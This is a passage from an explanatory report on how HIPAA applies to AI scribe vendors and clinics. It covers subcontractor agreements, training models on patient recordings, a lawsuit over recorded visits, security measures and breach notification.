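3. failing to comply with the Security Rule
4. failing to notify the provider, or the business associate above it, of a breach
5. using or disclosing PHI in a way the rules do not permit
6. failing to supply an electronic copy of PHI to the provider or patient, as the agreement specifies
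7. failing to make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to the minimum necessary
8. failing, in certain circumstances, to account for disclosures
9. failing to sign proper agreements with subcontractors
10. failing to take reasonable steps when a subcontractor materially violates its agreement

OCR can act against a vendor only for what is on this list. The contract still affects the vendor's liability, because item 5 covers any use that the agreement does not allow and the law does not require. But some promises may be enforceable only by the provider. If a vendor agrees to delete audio after a week but leaves it untouched on a secure server for a year, it has broken the contract, but it is less clear that it has "used" or "disclosed" anything.

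Item 5 also limits what a vendor can do in a dispute. HHS says blocking a customer's access to its own PHI may be an impermissible use, so a vendor that locks a clinic out of its unsigned drafts over an unpaid bill may be violating HIPAA.

### What remains the provider's duty

The provider must have the agreement in place before the first recording, and it remains responsible for its patients' rights even if it pays the vendor to handle their requests. For example, HIPAA limits what a patient can be charged for a copy of a record. If the vendor charges more, OCR can act only against the provider, because it cannot enforce the limit against a business associate.

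Providers do not have to supervise their vendors continuously, but the law firm Holland & Hart explains that they must act promptly on any violation they learn of. The firm quotes HHS's statement that a provider with "substantial and credible evidence" of a violation counts as knowing about it. Under the regulation, a provider that knows of a pattern of serious violations must take reasonable steps to end it and, if those steps fail, terminate the contract where feasible. In older guidance, HHS tells a provider that cannot terminate the contract to report the problem to OCR, but the 2014 text of the regulation does not include this step.

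A single draft containing another clinic's patient information might be an accident, but if several doctors at a clinic find such drafts, that is evidence of a pattern. The clinic can't leave their complaints with its IT department and later claim it didn't know about the problem.

A provider can also be liable for a violation it knew nothing about if the vendor was acting as its agent. According to an article on JD Supra, a website that publishes law firms' work, this depends on how much the provider controls things such as the tools, timing, location and people used for the work. A clinic that subscribes to a standard scribe has little such control. A hospital has much more if it tells the vendor's reviewers when to work, which software to use and how to correct each draft, so it is more likely to share the penalty if a reviewer leaks a recording.

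### The companies behind the vendor

A scribe vendor often builds its product from other companies' services, but the provider does not need a contract with each of them. Under the rule, as Bricker Graydon reproduces it, the provider obtains assurances from the vendor, and the vendor obtains them from its subcontractors. A subcontractor that passes PHI to its own subcontractors must do the same.

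| Who handles the data | What they handle | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Stored audio, transcripts and drafts, even if encrypted | Yes, with the vendor |
| Speech recognition service | The audio and the transcript | Yes, with the vendor |
| Language-model company | The transcript and the draft | Yes, with the vendor, or with the cloud host if the host supplies the model |
| Outside firm of human reviewers | Drafts, and audio to check them against | Yes, with the vendor |
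| The vendor's own employees | Whatever their work requires | No, because they belong to the vendor's workforce |
| Telephone or internet company that only carries the data | Data in transit | No, because it is a conduit |

For Ruth's visit, the clinic might sign one agreement while the vendor signs four. If the vendor runs its own speech recognition and language model on rented computers, it may need only the agreement with the company that hosts them.

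Each agreement has to contain the same restrictions as the one above it. If the clinic's agreement forbids the vendor to de-identify recordings for its own use, the vendor cannot let the speech recognition company do so. A subcontractor may also keep data longer than the vendor promised the clinic. For example, the vendor may delete every transcript after 24 hours while the language-model company keeps the text it receives for 30 days to look for misuse. A copy of the patients' conversations then remains with a company that the clinic's own agreement may never mention.

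A provider should take particular care with the language-model company's agreement because the company may sell several versions of the same model. The agreement can cover a service for businesses but exclude the public chatbot, or apply only when the customer has turned certain features off. The provider therefore can learn very little about coverage from the model's name. The provider should ask the vendor which of the company's services it uses, whether a signed agreement covers that exact service, and how long the company keeps the text.

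*Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026), a report by the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises organizations to confirm that their agreements explicitly permit access by everyone in the AI system, including subcontractors and hosting companies. It also recommends tracing where the data goes, including places that store it only briefly. Updates and new integrations can change the route, so a list of subcontractors from the day of purchase may soon be out of date. A provider can ask for notice before the vendor adds or replaces a subcontractor.

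### The minimum necessary standard

HIPAA requires reasonable efforts to limit the PHI in a use, disclosure or request to the minimum necessary for its purpose. The Privacy Rule exempts disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, but a scribe vendor is not a health care provider, so the exemption doesn't cover the audio a clinic sends it.

Sending the vendor the full consultation is probably defensible, although on a strict reading of the standard the clinic discloses too much whenever it includes small talk that never reaches the note. The law requires only reasonable efforts, and nobody can reliably sort the conversation in advance. Ruth's remark that she has missed a month of bookkeeping sounds like chat, but the doctor learns from it how badly the fall has affected her. The software has to process the whole conversation to find out which parts belong in the note. Leaving the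 microphone on while Ruth and Karen wait alone in the room would be much harder to justify.

The standard has more practical effect on what happens around the recording. A clinic and its vendor could:

- pause the recording when the conversation turns to something that does not belong in the note
- let the scribe read the patient's medication list but not the entire chart
- send the transcript to the language model without the chart heading, and add the patient's name and record number to the draft afterwards
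- show human reviewers only the passages that the software has marked as doubtful

Foley & Lardner accept that transcription will often involve identifiable information, but suggest that de-identified data may be enough for testing and analytics. For example, a vendor may not need identifiable data from Ruth's visit to test a new version of its software.

HHS's sample agreement offers two ways to write the minimum necessary standard into the contract. The vendor can promise to follow the provider's policies on the standard, or the parties can spell out specific limits. The first option works only if those policies cover recordings, and policies written for paper charts and billing records may not. Because the standard concerns using, disclosing and requesting PHI, neither option necessarily limits how long the vendor keeps the audio, so a time limit needs a separate clause.

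### Weak points in actual agreements

Public information about defects in these agreements comes largely from law firms, which describe the problems they see but don't measure how common they are. Morgan Lewis reports that many agreements with AI and other health technology vendors now permit the vendor to de-identify and aggregate data. This permission is lawful, and some hospitals may be happy to give it. But a hospital could sign without noticing it, allowing the vendor to build a collection of transcripts that it can keep after the contract ends.

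Foley & Lardner advise that the agreement with the vendor should settle who owns and controls the recordings, transcripts and drafts, match the provider's rules on retention and deletion, and define who does what after a breach. They also advise limiting the vendor's use of all the information it receives, including information that is not PHI. They do not report how often agreements fall short of this advice.

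An agreement can contain every term HIPAA requires and still not establish who owns the transcripts or when the vendor will delete the audio. A small clinic that accepts the vendor's standard form may have a valid agreement but little practical control over either. It can at least read the clauses on de-identification, retention and subcontractors before signing, and choose another product if the vendor will not change them.

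### Why "HIPAA compliant" is not a government certification

No government body has approved a vendor's scribe as HIPAA compliant, even if the vendor describes it that way or displays a certification badge. HHS's *Are we required to certify our organization's compliance with the standards?* explains that the Security Rule does not require certification and that the department does not endorse or recognize private certificates. The rule does require organizations to evaluate their own security periodically. They may hire an outside company to do this, but HHS can still find a violation afterwards.

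A certificate cannot replace the agreement either, according to HHS's *Instead of entering into a contract, can business associates self-certify* (2002).

An outside audit can still be useful evidence if the provider checks which systems the auditor examined and when. The audit may cover the vendor's servers but not the language-model company's. Compliance also depends on how the clinic uses the product. The same scribe may be lawful under a hospital contract but unlawful on the free plan, where the vendor offers no business associate agreement. It is more useful to ask a salesperson whether the company will sign one for the exact product and plan the clinic intends to buy.

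### When a clinician uses a consumer app

A doctor with a backlog of notes may record a visit on a consumer transcription app, or paste a transcript into a public chatbot to get a summary. Lawyers call this "shadow AI" because staff are using tools that the organization hasn't approved and doesn't monitor. Foley & Lardner warns that it can turn an ordinary compliance lapse into a regulatory investigation.

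A clinic that is a covered entity violates HIPAA if it uses the service to process or store electronic PHI without a business associate agreement with the vendor, even if no one hacks the app or misuses the recording. HHS cites a settlement with an organization that had stored the electronic PHI of more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without such an agreement. Signing one later would cover future visits but would not undo the earlier violation, and the clinic would still have to determine whether it has a breach to report.

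Deleting the patient's name before pasting a transcript into an AI tool rarely removes the need for a business associate agreement, because the rest is usually still PHI. Morgan Lewis says a patient could authorize the use of a public AI tool, but warns that this carries significant legal and reputational risks, including under state privacy laws.

The app company may become a business associate without knowing it. HIPAA gives it a defense if it corrects the problem within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, that it was holding PHI. OCR can allow longer. A company cannot use this defense if its ignorance came from its own willful neglect. A company that markets a "meeting assistant" to doctors' offices would have trouble arguing that it never expected to receive medical conversations.

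Once the vendor knows it holds patient data, it must either comply with the HIPAA rules or securely return the data, or destroy it if the clinic agrees. HHS recommends that the vendor document what it did. The clinic should ask for that documentation, because deleting a conversation from the doctor's phone does not show that the vendor has deleted its own copy.

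## Whether a vendor may use patient recordings to train or improve AI

A vendor needs the audio of a visit to draft the note. It may also want to keep the audio, the transcript and the clinician's corrections afterwards, because together they show where the software made mistakes. Developers train a model on these examples by adjusting its internal numbers until its output is closer to the corrected version. According to Foley & Lardner's *HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care*, vendors retrain many AI scribes on earlier visits and edited notes, which typically contain PHI.

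The Privacy Rule's permissions do not mention AI, so a vendor that wants to train AI on patients' recordings has to rely on a permission written for another purpose.

### Four uses of the same recording

A contract may let the vendor use data "to provide and improve the services", which can cover several activities that HIPAA treats differently. The table illustrates these activities using Ruth's visit.

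| Use | Example | Position under HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| Producing this patient's note | The vendor transcribes the audio and drafts a note about Ruth's hip | Allowed under a business associate agreement |
| Checking quality for this provider | The vendor compares drafts with signed notes and tells the clinic how often the dates were wrong | Generally allowed as part of the clinic's own operations, if the agreement covers it |
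| Improving the product for all customers | The vendor uses Ruth's recording to make the software better at understanding older patients, then updates it for every clinic | Disputed |
| Training a general model | Ruth's transcript helps train a language model that people also use for work unrelated to the clinic | Very hard to justify without Ruth's authorization or de-identification |

Some features fall between checking quality and improving the product. If the software learns from Dr Osei's edits to write shorter notes for Dr Osei alone, the vendor is still working for that clinic. But if the vendor uses the same edits to change everyone's notes, it is also developing its product.

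### The provider's health care operations

A provider may use PHI for its own "health care operations" without asking the patient, and a vendor may do that work on the provider's behalf. eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions* lists the activities that count, including quality improvement and general administration. The list also includes training, but only of people, such as medical students learning under supervision.

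The argument for including AI training is that accurate notes are part of good care. A clinic could ask its own staff to study recordings to find out why notes contain mistakes, so it could reasonably ask the vendor to do the same and correct the software.

However, the definition covers only activities "of the covered entity". When a vendor improves a product that it sells to hundreds of clinics, each clinic benefits somewhat, but the project is the vendor's. The definition also excludes quality studies whose primary purpose is to obtain generalizable knowledge, so a vendor that wants recordings to learn how patients speak in general may have trouble describing the work as one clinic's quality improvement.

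The vendor cannot instead justify this use as part of its own operations. Under the regulation in eCFR, a provider may disclose PHI for another organization's operations only if that organization is a covered entity and, normally, both organizations have had a relationship with the patient. A scribe vendor is usually not a covered entity.

Foley & Lardner concludes that training or product improvement needs patient authorization unless there is a strong case that it is part of the provider's own operations. Morgan Lewis advises against using PHI to train general-purpose models. It would allow other training only in a closed system developed by or for the provider, after a review of the HIPAA permissions and of what happens to the data later. A hospital that adapts a model to its own recordings and keeps it for its own use therefore has a reasonable argument that the training is part of its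 operations. That argument is much weaker for a product that the vendor sells to everyone.

### The vendor's management and administration

The agreement may let a vendor use PHI for its own "proper management and administration" if the use is necessary. A vendor could argue that managing a software company properly requires correcting and improving its software, and that real recordings are the only reliable way to find some faults.

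That argument works best for narrow tasks. If the software crashes whenever two people talk at once, an engineer may need a recording that caused the crash. Training a new version on a million visits is harder to describe as administration, and the vendor would have to explain why it needed identifiable recordings. Almost anything a company does to improve its business could count as managing it, so a broad reading would also undermine the general rule that a vendor may not use PHI in ways forbidden to the provider.

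The permission is even narrower if another company does the training. Unless the law requires the disclosure, the vendor must get reasonable assurances that that company will keep the information confidential, use it only for the purpose for which the vendor disclosed it, and report any breach of confidentiality.

### Data aggregation

A vendor may combine PHI from several providers if its agreements allow data aggregation. The eCFR definition limits the purpose to analyzing those providers' own health care operations. For example, a vendor could combine results from 40 clinics and tell each one how its error rate compares with the others'.

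The regulation describes analyses for the providers that supplied the data, whereas a vendor can sell a trained model to clinics that supplied nothing. The permission therefore fits an error report much better than a commercial model, although a vendor could argue that training also combines data from many providers and gives all of them better notes. Morgan Lewis warns that large, mixed data sets also increase the risk of re-identification.

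### A limited data set

A limited data set can include dates, which would help a vendor train software to handle follow-up appointments. Unaltered audio probably does not qualify, because a limited data set cannot contain voice prints, and the vendor would still have to find and remove every name in the transcripts.

The project must also fit one of the purposes that the rule allows for such data. Calling it health care operations raises the same objections as before. To call it research, the vendor must show that it designed the project "to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A university team that plans to publish its findings on speech recognition could probably show this, but a vendor that keeps its findings and model secret would find it harder. A vendor also cannot easily claim both purposes, because a study done mainly for generalizable knowledge does not count as quality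 improvement.

### Signed authorization

Ruth can sign a valid authorization that lets the clinic give her recordings to the vendor for training, including training a general model. This is the clearest option for identifiable audio. The form must describe the information, who will receive it and each purpose, so "to improve our services" may be too vague if the vendor plans to build a separate product.

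The clinic generally cannot add the authorization to its registration or treatment consent form, because the regulation restricts combining it with other documents. The clinic also cannot refuse to treat Ruth if she declines to sign. Her verbal agreement to be recorded is not enough, because ordinary consent does not replace an authorization where HIPAA requires one.

The form must also have an expiry date or event. A research authorization may list "none", but a form for commercial product development may do so only if the project is also research.

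The practical objection to requiring patients' permission is that a clinic would have to ask thousands of people and track their answers. Patients who agree may also differ from those who refuse, so the recordings may represent some groups poorly.

Ruth can revoke her authorization in writing, but that does not affect anything the clinic has already done in reliance on the authorization. The clinic would have to stop sending her new recordings to the vendor, but a model already trained on the old ones might stay in use. Removing one visit's influence from a trained model is much harder than deleting a file.

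When its contract ends, a vendor must return or destroy PHI "in any form" where feasible. This is a problem for a vendor that trained a language model on identifiable recordings without authorization, because such models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training text. If someone could get the model to produce a patient's name and medical details, the clinic could argue that the vendor still has that patient's PHI.

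### The vendor's right to de-identify

De-identification is the most practical route to training without patients' authorization. It involves two separate steps with different rules.

A vendor must use PHI, including names, dates and voices, to create a de-identified version. HHS therefore allows a business associate to de-identify PHI for a provider only to the extent that their agreement authorizes it. The work can count as the provider's health care operations, because the definition includes creating de-identified information, but the vendor still needs permission because the provider can choose which operations to delegate. If the agreement permits only transcription and drafting, the vendor may not also build a de-identified collection.

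Once the information meets the de-identification standard, it is no longer PHI, and the Privacy Rule does not restrict its use or disclosure. The vendor can train a general model on it, keep it after the clinic leaves, or sell it to another developer. HIPAA does not require the vendor to get patients' permission or share the proceeds. Any remaining limits come from the contract or other laws. If the vendor later identifies Ruth from the data, the information about her becomes PHI again.

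The main objection to training on de-identified data is that the data may not meet HIPAA's de-identification standard. Foley & Lardner report that vendors often fail to follow either Safe Harbor or Expert Determination strictly. They advise providers to ask which method the vendor used, what evidence it has on re-identification risk and, if it used an expert, what the expert's qualifications are. These questions are especially important for audio because it still contains the patient's voice.

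### When a deal becomes a sale of PHI

HIPAA prohibits providers and business associates from selling PHI without the patient's authorization. *HIPAA Final Rule*, a post that reproduces the regulation, defines a sale, with some exceptions, as a disclosure for which the provider or business associate receives remuneration, directly or indirectly, from the recipient or on the recipient's behalf, in exchange for the PHI. The authorization must state that the disclosure will result in remuneration.

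The rule covers non-financial remuneration as well as cash, according to *Sale of PHI HIPAA*, a guide by the compliance company Compliancy Group. Columbia University's *Sale of Protected Health Information (PHI)* requires the university's health care staff to obtain authorization for direct or indirect remuneration.

An ordinary scribe subscription is not a sale of PHI, because the clinic pays the vendor and receives nothing for its patients' information. But if the vendor takes $50 a month off the price for each doctor who lets it train on identifiable recordings, the arrangement fits the definition of a sale, because the clinic receives something of value from the company that gets the PHI. The same is true if the vendor provides the scribe for free in exchange for such recordings. The vendor would also be selling PHI if it gave identifiable transcripts to a model developer for money.

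Selling properly de-identified transcripts is not a sale of PHI. It is less clear whether a clinic sells PHI when it accepts a discount for letting the vendor de-identify its recordings, since the clinic still sends identifiable audio to the company offering the discount. The vendor could argue that it needs the audio to write the notes anyway, and that the discount pays only for the right to de-identify it. This argument is weaker if the scribe is free, because data may then be all the vendor gets for its work.

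### What a data-use clause permits

A vendor may describe how it uses data in a business associate agreement, a service contract and a public privacy policy, and a clinic has to read them together. The clauses below are invented examples.

| Wording | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| "To provide the services to the customer" | Covers drafting notes, and quality checks if the contract describes them as part of the service |
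| "To provide, maintain and improve the services" | May be meant to cover the product for all customers, but does not make that use of PHI lawful by itself |
| "To perform data aggregation" | Covers comparisons between providers; unlikely to cover training a commercial model |
| "To de-identify data and use it for any lawful purpose" | Allows any kind of training once the data meet the HIPAA standard |
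| "We will not train on your PHI" | Rules out training on identifiable data, but may leave the vendor free to train on de-identified data |

A salesperson can truthfully say that the vendor does not train on protected health information (PHI) even if it trains on de-identified transcripts of patient visits. A clinic that wants no training at all should prohibit training on both PHI and de-identified data. Foley & Lardner recommend that the contract state which data the vendor may use for training, and whether it de-identifies or keeps data after providing the service.

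### The arguments for and against training

Vendors can make a strong case that training on recordings of real visits improves accuracy. Actors do not interrupt each other as patients and doctors do, and a model trained on simulated visits may struggle with strong accents, illness or a crying child. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, cite research in which speech recognition made significantly more errors for African American speakers, and they attribute such gaps partly to limited training data. If vendors cannot train on recordings from a wide range of patients, notes may remain less accurate for the patients the software already serves badly.

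A vendor can also argue that training need not expose anyone. It already holds the recordings and can remove identifiers on its own servers, so no identifiable data would leave those servers. Or it could train a hospital's model inside that hospital's system. This argument depends on how well the vendor removes identifiers and who can access the data before they are removed.

The critics' main objection, made by Topaz and colleagues, is that patients speak to a doctor to get help with a health problem and may not expect a company to use the conversation for training or commercial development. They argue that doing so without consent could damage trust, especially in communities with a history of medical exploitation. They also object to companies using combined patient data to build new products, or selling it, without explicit consent to commercial use. De-identifying the data does not answer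 this objection, because patients still have not agreed to its use.

Critics also doubt that speech can be made anonymous, and some of the voice companies that Yuhan and colleagues interviewed had the same doubt. Altering the voices could remove the accents that made real recordings useful for training.

The amount of data makes the disagreement more pressing. Topaz and colleagues mention one health system where more than 7,000 physicians used AI scribes in over 2.5 million visits in 14 months. Their article is a commentary and does not measure what patients expect, but it raises two concerns that are hard to reconcile. Some of the communities that could gain the most from better training data also have strong historical reasons to distrust its collection. Asking for authorization would respect their choice, but if many people refused, the software might stay less accurate for their communities.

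### The lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital

A class action over these issues began in Ohio in November 2026. WHIO's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) reports that a mother, identified as Jane Doe, filed the complaint in federal court. She alleges that the hospital used the AI scribe Abridge to record her children's visits without meaningful informed consent. According to the complaint, nobody told the family that the tool was "capturing, and preserving every word spoken in the room".

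*Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) describes a lawsuit by a mother whose two children received mental health services and other care at the hospital. She alleges that recordings went to Abridge's servers, where the company used them to improve its products, and that families' private disclosures became "raw materials" for AI. She also alleges that the hospital failed to get proper consent from parents for this use, in some cases by leaving out details about training. She is asking the court to stop the hospital from using the tool and to award damages.

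Dayton Children's told Van Alstin that it strongly disputes the allegations, and described its technology as secure and HIPAA-compliant. The hospital had announced its partnership with Abridge in a news release, but that does not show what staff told a particular family.

Van Alstin writes that the case has already been granted class-action status, while WHIO reports only that it was filed as a class action. Courts normally decide whether a case can proceed for a whole class well after it is filed, so WHIO's description is more likely to be right. The complaint alleges that the hospital had adopted Abridge in all its clinics by May 2025. Van Alstin cites a local report from around that time that about a quarter of the hospital's providers were using ambient AI, although a tool can be available in every clinic without every clinician using it.

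Patients cannot sue under HIPAA itself, so cases like this depend on other laws. According to The HIPAA Journal, an earlier California suit over Abridge relies on the federal Wiretap Act and state privacy laws and does not allege a HIPAA violation. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a Pennsylvania case based on that state's wiretapping law.

Sending recordings to Abridge's servers would not by itself violate HIPAA if the hospital had a proper agreement with the company. If OCR investigated the alleged training, it would need to know what that agreement allowed and whether Abridge had de-identified the recordings first. If the agreement allowed the training and the recordings were properly de-identified, the training could comply with HIPAA even if the parents never knew about it. If Abridge trained on identifiable recordings to improve its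 product for other customers, the hospital and the company would have to defend that use under one of the disputed permissions or produce the parents' signed authorizations.

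## Securing recordings and notes, and reporting breaches

The Security Rule sets out how the vendor and the clinic must each secure their copies of a patient's recording. If the wrong person gets hold of PHI, the Breach Notification Rule determines whom the clinic and the vendor must tell, and by when.

### When speech becomes electronic PHI

The Security Rule covers what Ruth says to Dr Osei once it is stored on or sent through electronic media. Bricker Graydon reproduces the definition of electronic media, which includes hard drives, memory cards, the internet and private networks. The definition excludes certain transmissions "of voice, via telephone" if the information did not exist in electronic form immediately before the transmission.

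OCR interpreted that exception narrowly in its June 2022 guidance on telephone appointments. According to HHS, the Security Rule does not apply when the provider uses a traditional landline, whatever kind of phone the patient has. It does apply to calls over the internet or a mobile network, and to technology that electronically records or transcribes the session. If Dr Osei calls Ruth from a landline, the rule does not cover the call itself, but it does cover any recording, transcript or draft that a scribe produces from it.

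The Privacy Rule applies to the call either way. The guidance suggests that providers without a private room lower their voices and not use a speakerphone. An AI scribe that uses a desk microphone may need the speakerphone, so a clinic that uses such a scribe for telephone visits should find the doctor a private room.

In *OCR Issues New Guidance Applying Security Rule to Digital Voice Transmissions*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the guidance contradicts HHS's 2003 statement that person-to-person calls, video conferences and voicemail messages were outside the Security Rule. Under that earlier reading, a company that stored digital voice messages had to protect them under the Privacy Rule but did not need a full security program. The firm points out that internet calling and digital voicemail were already well established in 2003, so new technology does not explain the change.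 It adds that the guidance does not have the force of law.

A scribe vendor would gain little from this argument. The exception concerns voice sent by telephone, but most scribes record people talking in a room. Audio saved on the doctor's phone is in electronic storage before the upload begins. The transcript and the draft are text files, which the 2003 commentary on voice does not mention.

### Required and addressable measures

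The Security Rule sets broad standards, most of which include more detailed measures. eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* labels each measure "required" or "addressable". Clinics and vendors must always meet the standards and adopt the required measures.

The organization must assess whether an addressable measure is reasonable and appropriate in its own setting, and adopt it if so. If not, it must document why and use an equivalent alternative, if that would be reasonable. In deciding, it must consider its size and technical capabilities, the cost, and how likely and serious the risks are.

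Encryption is the most important addressable measure for a scribe. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Security Regulations* shows that HHS first proposed to require encryption on open networks such as the internet, then made it addressable in the final rule. Current phones and cloud services have encryption built in, so a clinic would struggle to explain why encrypting patient recordings was unreasonable.

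### A risk analysis for an AI scribe

The rest of a security program depends on the risk analysis, which HIPAA requires. The clinic and the vendor must each make an "accurate and thorough assessment" of the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the electronic PHI they hold. They must also re-evaluate their security when their operations change, and Foley & Lardner advises organizations to update the risk analysis when they adopt a scribe.

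OCR often penalizes organizations that skip the risk analysis. Its Risk Analysis Initiative had produced 14 enforcement actions by July 2026. Nixon Peabody's *Health plan settlement marks OCR’s 20th ransomware enforcement action* (2026) describes the fourteenth, in which a health plan paid $450,000 after a breach.

For recorded appointments, OCR's 2022 guidance suggests asking whether someone could intercept the transmission, whether an outsider could access the stored recordings or transcripts, and whether the device locks when idle. The table applies similar questions to each place where a scribe's data goes.

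| Place | Example of a threat | Safeguard | Status in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's phone | A visitor picks it up and opens yesterday's recordings | A separate login for each user | Required |
| | | Automatic logoff; encryption of saved audio | Addressable |
| Upload | Someone on the clinic's Wi-Fi intercepts the audio | An encrypted connection | Addressable |
| Vendor's servers | An employee plays a neighbor's recording | Limits on who can open files; logs of who does | Standards, always binding |
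| | | Regular review of the logs | Required |
| Vendor's subcontractors | The speech recognition company protects its copy poorly | A written contract with security terms | Required |
| Record system | Someone changes a draft without permission | Policies against improper alteration | Standard, always binding |
| | | A technical check that reveals tampering | Addressable |
| Old equipment | The clinic sells a phone that still holds audio | Secure disposal; wiping before reuse | Required |

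Access control includes closing accounts when people leave, which is addressable. McCarthy Tétrault's *AI Scribes and Privacy Risks* reports that a scribe used by a former physician at an Ontario hospital joined a virtual meeting about liver patients and recorded it without authorization. The hospital reported the breach to Ontario's privacy commissioner in December 2024. Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* reports that the commissioner's office made recommendations and asked for an update by late January 2026. A US hospital could have the same problem if a departed doctor's software still had access to its meetings. Closing the doctor's account in the record system would not be enough, because the scribe may get in through a calendar invitation.

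The HIPAA Security Rule requires a way to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic PHI. A log of sign-ins alone does not show which recordings a doctor played, so a clinic should ask the vendor whether it logs each time anyone, including the vendor's own engineers, opens, copies or exports a file.

In the Security Rule, integrity means only that nobody has altered or destroyed the information "in an unauthorized manner". If the software invents a symptom, the draft is wrong, but it is hard to call that an unauthorized alteration, because the clinic authorized the software to write the draft. Patients may still be harmed. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reports that scribes can make mistakes that are hard to detect and may lead to medical errors and lawsuits. A clinic that keeps the original draft and a log of every edit can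 find out later whether an error came from the software, the doctor or someone tampering with the file, but it then has another copy of the patient's information to protect.

Deletion can conflict with the duty to keep backups. The rule requires procedures for making retrievable exact copies of electronic PHI, so a recording the vendor has deleted from its main server may survive in a backup. However long the clinic decides to keep audio, its deletion schedule has to include the backups.

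The rule also requires a plan for working in an emergency. If the vendor's servers fail, doctors can write the day's notes themselves, but they may not be able to open drafts waiting for signature. The clinic should know in advance whether it can access those drafts another way.

### The overhaul proposed in January 2025

HHS had planned to finalize its overhaul of the Security Rule in May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the department has moved the date to July 2027, reclassified the rule from "final rule stage" to "long term actions" and left it out of the 2026 Agency Rule List. According to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit aging-care providers, agencies use the long-term category for rules they don't expect to act on within 12 months. The new date is a projection, and HHS can change it again.

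Higgins and Hafkey (2026), in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, list the main changes. The proposal would abolish the distinction between required and addressable measures and make them all mandatory. A scribe vendor would have to:

- meet expanded requirements for encryption and for multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password
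- keep an inventory of its technology and a map of its network
- update its risk analysis and audit its own compliance at least once a year
- scan for weaknesses every six months and hire or assign people to attempt a break-in every year

Clinics would have to get written verification from each vendor, at least once a year, that certain technical safeguards are in place. The Security Rule currently requires a clinic to get the vendor's written promise to comply, but does not require regular confirmation. The new duty would help small clinics most, because few of them can persuade a large vendor to answer security questions voluntarily.

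All the changes on that list would apply to any software that handles electronic PHI, including AI scribes. The inventory and network map could be demanding for a scribe vendor with several subcontractors.

Hospitals and other organizations have objected to the cost of the proposed rule. HHS estimated it at about $9 billion in the first year and roughly $6 billion in each of the next four, according to Coalfire's *The HIPAA Security Rule Update Is Delayed to July 2027*. The proposal drew nearly 5,000 public comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. Alston & Bird's *HIPAA Security Rule Still on Track for Finalization* notes that organizations would have 240 days to comply if HHS finalized the rule as proposed. There is also pressure to adopt the rule. Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) cites the 2024 ransomware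 attack on Change Healthcare, which caused the largest breach of health data in US history.

The EHR Association objects that the proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any, so organizations would have to guess what satisfies the requirement. It wants HHS to cite specific federal guidelines, and would prefer that HHS issue a second proposal rather than a final rule based on the first.

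### What counts as a breach

Under eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, a breach is an acquisition, access, use or disclosure of PHI that the Privacy Rule does not permit and that compromises the security or privacy of the information. The rule presumes that any such event is a breach. To rebut the presumption, the clinic or vendor has to demonstrate a low probability that someone has compromised the PHI, after considering at least four factors:

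1. what the PHI contained, including the kinds of identifier and how easily someone could re-identify the patient
2. who used it or received it
3. whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
4. how far the organization has reduced the risk

The burden of proof is on the organization. If it cannot show what happened, it has to treat the event as a breach.

Three kinds of mistake are not breaches. The first is unintentional access by a staff member acting in good faith and within their authority. The second is an accidental disclosure between two people at the same organization who are both authorized to access PHI. The third is a disclosure to an outsider who, the organization believes in good faith, could not reasonably have retained the information. The first two exclusions do not apply if someone then uses or discloses the information improperly.

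Whether a misfiled draft counts as a breach can depend on who sees it. Suppose the scribe files Ruth's draft in the chart of another patient, Mr Lund. If a nurse at the clinic opens it while preparing for Mr Lund's visit, notices the error and has it moved, the clinic can probably rely on the first exclusion. If Mr Lund reads it first in his online account, an outsider has seen Ruth's name and medical history and could have kept a copy. The clinic might still argue that the risk is low if he reported the mistake at once and confirmed that he had saved nothing. In both cases, the clinic must also correct Mr Lund's chart, because otherwise another doctor may treat him for Ruth's hip problem.

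Notification is required only for breaches of "unsecured" PHI. PHI is secured if a method specified by HHS makes it unusable, unreadable or indecipherable to unauthorized people. HHS refers to publications of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to define these methods. According to ASHA's *HIPAA Security Technical Safeguards*, a guide for speech and hearing professionals, properly encrypted data would not require notice, but passwords and other access controls are not enough by themselves. For example, a clinic need not notify patients if a thief takes a phone containing encrypted recordings and cannot unlock it, but a breach is presumed if the recordings are unencrypted behind a login screen.

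### The 60-day limits

The vendor must notify the clinic of a breach, and the clinic must notify the patients. Each must act "without unreasonable delay" and no later than 60 calendar days after discovering the breach. The 60 days is an outer limit, so an organization that had all the facts after a week could violate the rule by waiting until day 59.

A breach counts as discovered on the first day the organization knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence, so a vendor cannot postpone its reporting deadline by leaving security alerts unread.

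The two periods can run one after the other. If the vendor tells the clinic on day 60, the clinic's own 60 days normally start then, so a patient might hear nothing until day 120. But if the vendor acts as the clinic's agent, the rule treats the clinic as knowing whatever the vendor knows, so both deadlines would fall on day 60. A clinic can avoid much of this delay by negotiating a shorter reporting deadline in the business associate agreement.

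The notice to patients must be in plain language and explain what happened, what kinds of information the breach involved, how patients can protect themselves, what the clinic is doing in response and how to ask questions. The clinic normally sends it by first-class mail, or by email if the patient has agreed. If a breach affects 500 or more people, the clinic must report it to HHS at the same time as it notifies the patients. It has until 60 days after the end of the calendar year to report smaller breaches. If a breach affects more than 500 residents of one state, the clinic must also notify prominent media there. Police can ask for a delay if notice would impede a criminal investigation.

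### A worked case: audio in an open folder

Suppose an engineer at the vendor copies recordings of 640 patients, one visit each, into a cloud folder to investigate a fault. All the patients, including Ruth, live in Oregon. The engineer forgets to restrict access, so anyone with the web address can open the folder. A colleague notices three weeks later and restricts access.

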